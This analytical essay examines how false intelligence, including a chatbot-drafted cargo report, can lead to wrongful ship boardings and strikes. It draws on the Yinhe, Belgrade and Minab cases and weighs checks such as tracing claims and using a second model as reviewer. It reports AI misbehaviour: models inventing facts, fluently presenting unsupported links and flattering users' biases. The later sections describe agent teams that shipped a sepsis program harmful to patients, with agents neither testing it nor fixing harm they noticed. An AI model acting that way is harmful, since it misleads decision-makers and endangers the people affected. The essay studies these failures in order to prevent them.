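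At sea, the US has sometimes struck boats when it could have tried to search them and question the people aboard. On 2 September 2025 it attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it suspected of smuggling drugs, with 11 people aboard. Three government officials told The Intercept (2026) that Defense Secretary Hegseth had signed an order a month earlier to attack such boats and kill their crews. Officials disagreed about where the boat was going. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was probably headed to Trinidad or another Caribbean country, while President Trump said it was headed to the United States. The boat had turned around before the first of four strikes, according to reporting collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

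### When may a warship board a foreign ship?

On the high seas, only the country whose flag a merchant ship flies normally has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a merchant ship that is reasonably suspected of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, of having no nationality, or of having the same nationality as the warship. These grounds do not include carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. The US has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary law.

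A warship can also board a merchant ship if the ship's flag country consents. The US has agreements to speed up consent when it suspects a weapons cargo with Liberia, Panama and several other countries that register many merchant ships, but not with China. Under the Liberian agreement, the US can treat the lack of a reply within two hours as consent. If the ship in the 2026 episode was Chinese-owned but flew a Liberian flag, the planners had a quick peacetime route to boarding it, whereas if it flew the Chinese flag, they would have had to ask China for consent. The UN sanctions on Iran, which came back into force in September 2025 over Chinese and Russian objections, also require the flag country's consent for inspections on the high seas.

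War gives a navy wider powers. A country at war may stop neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters and search them for contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that could help it fight. If it has declared a blockade, its warships may also capture any vessel that tries to break it, whatever the cargo. The US had been fighting Iran since 28 February, so the law of naval warfare was probably its best legal basis for stopping a Chinese ship that spring. But CNN's account and the retellings don't identify the legal authority the planners relied on.

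The ship's destination was unknown, and weapons components would be contraband only if they were on their way to Iran. A report that identified the cargo correctly but got the destination wrong could still lead a boarding party onto a ship it had no right to stop.

In both peace and war, the law requires only reasonable suspicion to search a ship, since the purpose of a search is to find out whether the suspicion is right. A convincing report in an official format may therefore be enough by itself. In peacetime, though, if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the country that boarded the ship must compensate for any loss.

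### What must an attacker check?

Attackers face a stricter test. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If they are unsure whether a school is a military target, they must presume that it is civilian. The US never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

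"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A gunner under fire may have seconds to decide, but planners who have had a fixed building on file for years have far less excuse for not looking at a recent photograph.

Janina Dill, an Oxford expert on the laws of war, told The New York Times (2026) that attackers must "verify the status" of what they target and could violate international law if they don't. An honest mistake is therefore not automatically a violation, but a planner's failure to check does not excuse a mistake. The protocol's phrase "those who plan" can include the staff who put the target file together. If an analyst on that staff accepts a chatbot's description of a building without checking it, the commander who signs the order may have acted reasonably on the information he was given, even though the force as a whole did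 not take the precautions it could have.

### The Yinhe, 1993

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking Iran two chemicals that can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it. US warships and aircraft followed the ship, ports in the region turned it away under American pressure, and it waited at sea for more than three weeks.

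Washington and Beijing finally agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi inspectors went through the cargo with American experts present, and by 4 September they had established that the chemicals weren't there. The US refused to apologise. Its officials said they had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which proved wrong.

That explanation should worry anyone who relies on several sources agreeing. The physical search worked where comparing sources had failed, partly because it was slow enough for the two governments to settle on a place and on inspectors both would accept. The search also caused a grievance that people in China still bring up more than 30 years later.

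### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, mistaking it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July. His officers had the right street address for the procurement agency, but they worked out its position on the map from house numbers on other streets and arrived at the wrong building. The databases that should have caught this all still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer suspected a mistake and phoned the military headquarters in Italy, but the mission went ahead.

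China has never accepted this account. In October 1999, two European newspapers cited NATO sources as saying the attack was deliberate. The US denied it. If Tenet was right, every step after nomination used the same wrong location. The crew hit the coordinates they had, and nobody on the ground in Belgrade had a chance to correct them.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. As of June, the US had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

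The school stood beside that base, on land that was once part of the military compound. A stray missile is an unlikely explanation for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons. Analysts cited in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, at least one of them from an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that outdated targeting information might explain why the school was among the buildings hit.

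#### What the investigators found

The Pentagon has not released its findings. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In early July, Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a formal release. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Pentagon officials then planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections.

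What the public knows about the report therefore comes from leaks, mainly to Bloomberg in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a strongly anti-Trump newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's reporting in detail. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists much the same causes, but it also summarises Bloomberg and so adds no independent support.

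According to Erfan's summary, American databases had listed the compound as military for years. By 2017, the school apparently had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

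Most of the staff who might have checked the site again were gone. On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

At this stage, staff used Maven, an AI system built by the software company Palantir, to do in minutes what had once taken them hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

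#### Did AI cause the strike?

Erfan's headline goes further than his article, which describes AI as one of several failures. Albergotti had reported as early as March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites sources who said that Claude and other AI tools helped to flag potential targets in the war, but this doesn't show that any of these tools picked the school. None of these accounts describes a language model writing or changing the school's database entry, which was out of date long before current chatbots existed.

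The leaks support a narrower charge, an error of omission in which people relied on a machine to catch faults it wasn't checking for. AI probably also contributed by speeding up approvals, helping a force approve more than 1,000 targets in a day. But a slower staff using the same database could also have hit the school, just as staff hit the embassy in 1999.

The military has responded by using more AI. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded AI checks of its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. This is a reasonable use of the technology because the evidence was available, as the school had a website and had been visible online for years.

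A boarding party would have seen children, but the attack itself gave no such last chance to correct the file. Operators can redirect recent Tomahawks in flight, but someone has to know there is a reason to do so, and the teachers trying to get the pupils home that morning had no way to reach that person.

| Case | What the intelligence got wrong | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe, 1993 | The cargo | Comparison of several sources | A search in port |
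| Belgrade, 1999 | The location of a building | Out-of-date databases, and a warning that didn't get through | Nothing |
| Minab, 2026 | The use of a building | Review of an old record, and a note in an unconnected system | Nothing |

### Did people make the same mistakes without AI?

Faulty intelligence led to military action before AI was involved. Global Times' *美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article about the ship episode, reports that some social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own weak analysis. The article also cites two older errors, the claims about Iraq's weapons and the 1998 missile attack on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The US had linked that factory to nerve gas based largely on a soil sample, and never produced convincing public evidence that it made weapons.

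The three cases strengthen the objection. Language models played no part in the 1993 and 1999 cases, and the decisive error at Minab was an outdated record. An agency that banned chatbots would still have outdated databases and unanswered phone calls. But the objection shows only that such errors can happen without AI, not that they will be as frequent or as easy to catch with it.

The Belgrade target was the only one the CIA nominated in the whole campaign, and several officers contributed to the mistake. In the ship episode, one analyst using a chatbot was apparently enough to cause the error. When a plausible report takes minutes to write, the same few reviewers can receive far more of them, and each new report leaves less attention for older files that need updating.

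It is harder to blame language models for haste. The military rushed in 2026 because it was at war, and commanders rushed in earlier wars too. Still, the Yinhe's weeks at sea gave American officials time to be wrong without hurting anyone. A tool that turns a raw intercept into a finished report faster leaves less time for a colleague to ask about customs codes, and the rest of the process doesn't slow down to make up for the lost time.

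False reports could also look reliable before AI. The coordinates for the embassy looked as precise as surveyed ones, and reviewers who saw only the numbers had no reason to suspect that they came from a guess based on house numbers. With language models, the written explanation can be misleading in the same way. Analysts who were hurried or confused used to write paragraphs that showed it, and an experienced supervisor could often notice. A chatbot writes as smoothly about an invented claim as about a well-supported one.

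The largest change may be that a chatbot, rather than an analyst, writes the conclusion. After the Belgrade bombing, investigators could ask the officers how they had found the building, repeat the method and see where it went wrong. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. An analyst who pasted in a chatbot's conclusion may be unable to explain it, and asking the chatbot again may produce a different answer. If the agency saves the prompt, the documents and the answer, though, investigators will have a better record of the reasoning than they had after Belgrade.

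The objection is right about where these errors come from, but it is much less reassuring about how many to expect. Language models probably add new false reports to a system that already let some through. They could also remove old errors like the one at Minab if agencies use them to re-check files. The public evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, and the answer will depend on whether an office uses a model to write new reports or to look for faults in old ones.

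### How could boarding a Chinese ship escalate?

In most boardings, the captain cooperates and the ship is delayed a few hours. If the captain refuses to stop, the warship can fire across the bow and then at the engines or rudder, and armed sailors can come down ropes from a helicopter. Under the law of naval warfare, a neutral merchant ship that resists a search after a warning can become a lawful target. American commanders might then consider their use of force measured, while Beijing considers it an attack on a civilian crew.

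Chinese forces could also be close. China's navy has run escort patrols off the Horn of Africa since 2008 and has had a base in Djibouti since 2017. If a captain called for help, a Chinese warship might come, and its commander would have to decide quickly whether to watch, block the Americans' path or threaten to fire. His orders would have been written for dealing with pirates.

Away from the ship, China could hold American vessels or citizens, restrict exports that American industry needs, or put pressure on US forces near Taiwan. The public in each country would then demand that its government not back down.

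A false report makes several of these steps more dangerous. A commander who believes there are nuclear components on board will accept risks he wouldn't take over smuggled cigarettes, and his boarding party will arrive expecting a fight. If the team finds ambiguous equipment, such as converters that could suit a factory or a centrifuge hall, he may seize the ship to be safe, which turns a delay into a long dispute. If the team finds only phone chargers, the US has used force against a Chinese crew over harmless cargo. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether to believe it was a mistake. Many people in China never believed the embassy bombing was a mistake, and they might find it even harder to accept that a chatbot had misread the cargo.

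Past crises between the United States and China suggest that one mistaken boarding would have been unlikely to start a war. After the embassy bombing, crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan and the Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Neither crisis led to fighting, nor did the Yinhe affair. But China's navy was much weaker in those years, and in spring 2026 American forces in the region were already at war, with aircraft and ships ready to shoot.

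The US would also have had less forceful options, such as questioning the ship's owner, asking Beijing for consent or following the ship to a port where neutral inspectors could open the crates. Each gives a smuggler some warning. That is a smaller drawback than it seems for a slow merchant ship under constant watch, because if the crew threw the components overboard, the buyer still wouldn't get them.

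## Which checks would stop a false report?

As an invented example, suppose a large command sends out 10,000 intelligence reports a month and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain a serious false claim. If 5 per cent of those false claims could prompt military action, such as boarding a ship, that would be 10 a month.

The command has three checks: the analyst rereads her draft, a supervisor reviews it, and the operations staff go over it before they plan anything. If each check catches 70 per cent of the false reports that reach it, the number that get through each month is

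10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27

or about three a year. This assumes that the checks are independent, so that a report which has fooled the analyst is no more likely than any other to fool the supervisor. In practice it usually is more likely. The errors that survive the first check are the ones that look right, and the supervisor reads the same smooth paragraph with the same gaps in it. If the supervisor and the operations staff each catch only 20 per cent of what reaches them, the number becomes

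10 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92

a month, or 23 a year.

An agency could easily overestimate how much its supervisors add to the analyst's checks. If it tested them on a random batch of faulty reports, they might well catch 70 per cent, because many of the errors would be easy ones that the analyst would have caught too. To measure how well the checks work together, the agency would have to plant errors at the start of the chain and count how many reached the end.

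Adding more readers of the same kind helps little. A fourth reader who catches 20 per cent cuts the 1.92 to 1.54. Making one of the two later checks properly independent, so that it catches 70 per cent again, cuts the 1.92 to 0.72. The command would need seven of the weaker readers after the analyst to get below 0.72.

Checks also delay true reports. If each of the three checks delays 5 per cent of them, about 14 per cent of true reports will arrive late.

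### Why most alarms about rare cargoes are false

Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries components for nuclear weapons. A screening tool flags 99 per cent of the ships that do and only 0.1 per cent of the ships that don't, which is probably better than any real tool could manage. Among 100,000 ships, it will almost certainly flag the guilty one, along with about 100 innocent ones:

chance that a flag is right = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent

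An officer who hears that the tool catches 99 per cent of such cargoes may assume that a flagged ship is 99 per cent likely to be carrying one. If an analyst asks a chatbot which weapons components are on board, the chatbot is presumably much worse at clearing innocent ships. If it named a component for 5 per cent of innocent ships, only about one in 5,000 of its flags would be right.

Analysts don't pick ships at random. If earlier intelligence has narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 100 carries such a cargo, about 91 per cent of the same tool's flags are correct. So a supervisor should ask why the analyst was looking at this ship before asking what the chatbot found. In the Tolvar example, the analyst's reasons were a customs code that covers phone chargers and a message that doesn't mention a ship.

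The table applies six checks to the Tolvar report. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each claim to its original | "Frequency" and "for uranium centrifuges" | A false manifest, or a document the model left out | About two minutes a claim |
| A second source of independent origin | The wrong conclusion about the cargo | Deception that reaches both sources | Hours to weeks, and there may be no such source |
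| A label on AI-written passages | Nothing by itself | Everything, if readers ignore it | Seconds |
| A reader who hasn't seen the draft | The unsupported link between the ship and Tolvar | A mistranslated message | Up to a second analyst's full time |
| A second model | Words that no document supports | Errors it shares with the first model | Seconds, plus false alarms |
| A mandatory check before force | Errors that everyone else passed on | Anything the originals can't settle | A delay to the operation |

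### Tracing every claim to its original

If a report contains 30 claims and each takes two minutes to trace, tracing them all takes an hour. Doing this for 10,000 reports a month would take more than 60 people working full-time, and could use up most of the time the drafting tool saved.

Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chinese institute that designed the J-20 stealth fighter, raised the same objection in a June 2026 paper on hallucinations in defence intelligence. The paper appeared in *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, a journal run by the state arms maker Norinco, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026), which draws on a South China Morning Post report. Zhang considers language models good at searching large volumes of data and analysing weapons performance. But they can invent a foreign aircraft's length, payload or combat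 radius, and get a radar's range and frequency bands wrong. Designers start from what they believe about the enemy's radar, so the wrong bands could lead them to shape a stealth aircraft to evade a radar that doesn't exist.

SecurityLab's Russian article *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (2026) adds that a model summarising intelligence can invent bases, units and troop movements, which a simulation would then treat as real. If specialists had to recheck every fact, they would lose much of the speed they adopted the model for. The proposed remedy is several layers of checking, such as linking models to verified military databases so that software can compare their answers with known specifications. SecurityLab took the story from another website, so these details are third-hand at best.

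Databases work well against the errors that worry an aircraft designer, such as a wrong figure for a fighter's length. Somebody has probably recorded the correct length, and software can look it up. No database lists what is in the crates on a particular ship, but software could still have looked up code 8504.40 and warned the analyst that it covers phone chargers, which would have made most people pause.

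Tracing also becomes practical if the agency does it only for reports that could prompt action. If those are 5 per cent of all reports, tracing every claim in them takes 500 hours a month, or about three people's work. It is hard to know which reports those are, because a line from a routine report can turn up in an operations brief a week later. Somebody therefore also needs to trace the claim when an officer first proposes to act on it.

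When a sentence joins facts from two documents, the connection also needs a source, and ordinary citations don't supply one. An internal rule would address this by requiring the sentence to either cite a source for the connection or state that the analyst is assuming it. The rule can't catch a smuggler's false manifest, because a report could cite the manifest accurately and still be wrong.

### A second source, and what British officials asked for

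A second source can expose a false report if it is independent of the first. In the example of the screening tool, a flag is right about 1 per cent of the time. If a second tool of the same quality also flags the ship, using unrelated evidence, the chance that the flags are right rises to about 91 per cent. If the second tool reads the same garbled shipping record as the first, the chance stays close to 1 per cent.

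Senior British officials asked for this kind of support when researchers gave them fictional AI-based intelligence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which was run by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using the output of an invented but technically plausible classification system.

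All the officials were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model they couldn't interpret, and they wanted supporting evidence that they could. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to establish its cause. They considered its output a good reason to investigate further, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

By that standard, the Tolvar report's claim that a ship is carrying 40 converters would be more acceptable than its claim about what they are for, which would need other support. The officials would have asked for the manufacturer's data sheet before they sent a boarding party. Readers of the report about the real Chinese ship might have responded the same way if they had known how the analyst produced it.

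The exercise probably shows officials at their most careful. They knew that researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. The study also excluded operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to board a ship. A commander who must decide before a ship leaves his area has less time to wait for a data sheet than a minister's adviser does.

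Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as they became used to AI. That is fine if the systems have proved accurate, but officials can get used to a system even if it hasn't become more accurate.

Corroboration takes a lot of resources, and sometimes none is available. It can also fail: in 1993, several sources agreed about the Yinhe's cargo and all were wrong. Still, a second source is the only check in the table that could have shown what was in the Tolvar crates without someone opening them.

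### When to label AI-written passages

The British officials could ask for corroboration because the researchers had told them that the evidence came from AI. A label on a real report gives its readers the same chance. The label doesn't detect errors, so its value depends on what readers do when they see it.

Most participants in the CETaS study thought that a finished product need only state that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues don't think every use needs a label. A notice could clutter the report if an analyst used AI only to help corroborate a source, and a long description of a tool could lead readers to give its output more weight. They wanted Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts, to set the threshold.

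A notice saying only that AI was used made more sense in 2024 than it does now. If analysts use a model somewhere in nearly every report, a notice on every report can't help an operations officer decide which one to doubt. The officer needs a note on the specific sentence, such as "drafted by a model; analyst has not opened the manifest". The note takes seconds to write, and some analysts would open the manifest rather than admit they hadn't.

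Hughes and colleagues propose conveying uncertainty by condensing the technical facts about a model in stages. An analyst would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help her choose among the standard British terms for likelihood and confidence.

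This suits a classifier that has answered thousands of similar questions and has a measured error rate much better than it suits a chatbot's paragraph about a cargo. The chatbot may have no track record on such questions, and a single rating for the whole paragraph would hide that "40 converters" is well supported while "for uranium centrifuges" has no evidence behind it. Condensing the detail at each stage also removed the doubts about the Tolvar claim before it reached the operations brief.

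Hughes and colleagues would keep the fuller information in an annex for readers who ask for it. Their own exercise suggests that those readers would be the ones who already know about technology. The officials with that knowledge led the discussion, while the others couldn't take part in some of it, and one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

Besides the guidance for analysts and the optional annexes, the study recommended a review of analysts' training needs, basic briefings on AI for decision-makers, short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence. The head of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees the government's main assessments, welcomed the work in a foreword. This showed official interest, but it did not commit anyone to carrying out the recommendations,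 which had no deadlines.

### A reader who hasn't seen the draft

A supervisor who has read that 40 static converters are "for uranium centrifuges" can't easily set that claim aside. Hughes and colleagues list this bias, known as anchoring, among those that AI could amplify. In their example, an early AI-based report predicts an imminent attack and still influences decision-makers after human analysts judge the risk to be lower.

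One check is to give a colleague the manifest and the message, but not the draft, and ask her what they show. Anyone who then compares her answer with the draft can see what the chatbot added.

Starting from a neutral question is as important as not seeing the draft. In June 2026, the newspaper of China's armed forces warned about models that alter facts to match their users' biases (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A colleague who writes her own question doesn't inherit the first analyst's assumption that there are weapons on board. But she loses that advantage if she pastes the two documents into the same chatbot and reads its answer before forming her own.

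Repeating the whole analysis might take 15 minutes for two short documents, but it could take days for a report that draws on a search of 3,000 files. The agency could give the second reader only the documents cited for the main judgement. She could then test whether they support it, but she would not see a contrary document that the model had left out. She would also be fooled by a bad translation, just as the first analyst was.

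The principle behind blind readings has a good deal of support. The 2004 Butler Review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons called for a culture that encourages people to challenge assessments. One official interviewed for the CETaS study wanted "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question what a machine had produced. An analyst can't skip a blind reading by clicking "approve". An agency could plant errors to measure how many more a blind reading catches than an ordinary review.

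### A second model as reviewer

Asking another model to review the draft takes far fewer resources. Participants in the CETaS study suggested using AI to argue against assessments and to challenge the output of other AI models.

The best recent reason for caution comes from a study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of these agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

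The team was compared with a single agent working alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with the two least capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers, who had to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They also tried each arrangement with reviewers told to test the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent, with the power to change any file, was responsible for meeting it.

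The reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

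The result was less clear on another task, a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points. Combining a safety lead with a written specification still helped most reliably, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well.

A team of models could fail in the same way over Tolvar. One model reads the manifest, another translates the message, a third writes the report and a fourth reviews the text. Each could do its own job well without checking whether the manifest and the message concern the same converters. A fifth model reviewing the fourth would probably not help. A person or a model has to be responsible for the claim that this ship is carrying weapons components, and needs access to both documents and the power to hold the report.

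The comparison is limited because the agents in the experiment were choosing between safety and cost, not looking for false sentences, and all of them ran on Claude models. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a second model would miss the word "frequency" if told to compare each word with the manifest, and the model would probably catch it. A model from another developer is a better choice for this check than a second copy of the first model, which may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

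False alarms are an easily overlooked problem with this check. If the reviewing model wrongly flags one sentence in ten, a 30-sentence report will have three false alarms. After a week of this, the analyst will be dismissing the flags without reading them, including the one about centrifuges.

### A mandatory check before force

In the case of the Chinese ship, the only check known to have worked came just before the operation, when officials went back to the intelligence. A mandatory version would require an officer from outside the reporting chain to read the original documents behind the central claim. This check should happen before the aircraft take off, because an operation already under way is harder to call off.

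In the calculation at the start, 1.92 false reports a month got past the checks. If this officer caught 70 per cent of them, 0.58 a month would remain, or about seven a year. The check would add little work because planned boardings are far less common than reports. Self-defence would need an exception.

The officer should also ask what the tool was built to do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to examine an AI decision support system's scope, its data, and how well its users understand its output before they rely on it. Scope is the most useful of these to check for a chatbot. Some military tools have a single job, such as working out from an image what a sniper could see from a given spot, and a force can test them thoroughly. Companies have demonstrated language-model assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence,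 propose plans and send commands to drones. Users will tend to use such an assistant for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

A system can also fail at a task it once did well. Probasco and colleagues point out that models that had accurately predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They list spotting unusual ship movements among the proposed military uses, and war changes shipping at least as abruptly. Merchant captains take long detours and switch off their tracking signals to avoid attack, so a model trained on peacetime traffic might flag many of the ships in the Gulf as suspicious.

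Before a boarding, it is worth asking the analyst whether anyone has tested the tool on that question, in those conditions. In the case of the Chinese ship, probably no one had.

A final check still depends on what the original documents contain, and before the Belgrade bombing the databases were out of date. If the documents are inconclusive, the reviewer can say so, and the commander can then choose a less forceful way to find out.

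### What current US rules require

None of the main American rules on military AI clearly required anyone to check the report about the ship against its sources.

Schuler notes that the Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and hold personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement. In the wording the Pentagon adopted in 2020, "traceable" refers to the system. Staff should understand how the technology works, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. A chatbot could meet that requirement even if nobody knew where it got the words "uranium centrifuges".

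Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI and force, and it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A chatbot that drafts a report isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even if the report leads to a missile strike. Unless a later revision has widened the directive, people can comply with it fully and still attack the wrong building, because a human decided to fire.

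ODNI's Directive 505, with its rules on accountability and on notices to recipients, comes closer, but it may not bind a special operations command.

The most relevant rule is in a framework for AI in national security that the Biden White House issued in October 2024. It prohibited the military and the intelligence agencies from distributing reports or analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. The rule may no longer be in force, because in January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of policies that stemmed from Biden's main executive order on AI, including the framework. Even if it is, an analyst who changed a few words could argue that her report was no longer based "solely" on AI.

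A command can write a stricter rule, but the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could waive it. Only Congress can create a check that the board can't waive. A short law could require a named officer to open the original sources for the central claim before US forces board a foreign ship or strike a planned target, with an exception for self-defence. The law wouldn't have to mention AI. Leaving it out would avoid disputes over whether the analyst's software counted as AI, and the law would also cover errors like the one in Belgrade.

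### Who answers for an error?

On paper, a person is always responsible for stopping a false report. Hughes and colleagues hold the analyst, and the organisation that issues the assessment, responsible for weighing a model's error rates and limitations. American policy also makes staff accountable. The Chinese military's newspaper has taken a similar line for years, according to Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). A 2025 article in the newspaper argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

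This does more to settle whom to blame than to prevent the mistake. It is fair to hold an analyst to account for not opening a manifest, but she can't measure how often a model invents links between documents and may never see the figures. The CETaS proposal for accreditation divides the job more sensibly. A central programme would set minimum standards, and each organisation would test whether a system is fit for a particular task. The organisation would be responsible for giving its staff an unsuitable tool, and the analyst would be responsible for the claims she made with it.

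After a mistake, an American service member who neglected a duty can be punished for dereliction under military law, and a civilian analyst can lose her job or clearance. Foreign victims have much less chance of a hearing. The owners of the Sudanese factory that the US destroyed in 1998 sued the government, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it raised a political question that judges shouldn't decide. Governments sometimes settle between themselves. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the US paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

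Punishment can also make the next error harder to catch. If an agency disciplines an analyst for using a chatbot, her colleagues will keep using chatbots but stop mentioning it. The agency would do better to treat honest mistakes leniently and severely punish anyone who hides the use of a model or falsely claims to have read a source.

An investigator needs to know who did what, so a report could name the person who opened the original documents and the person who approved its release. An operations officer who doubted a report's claim about centrifuges would then also know whom to phone.
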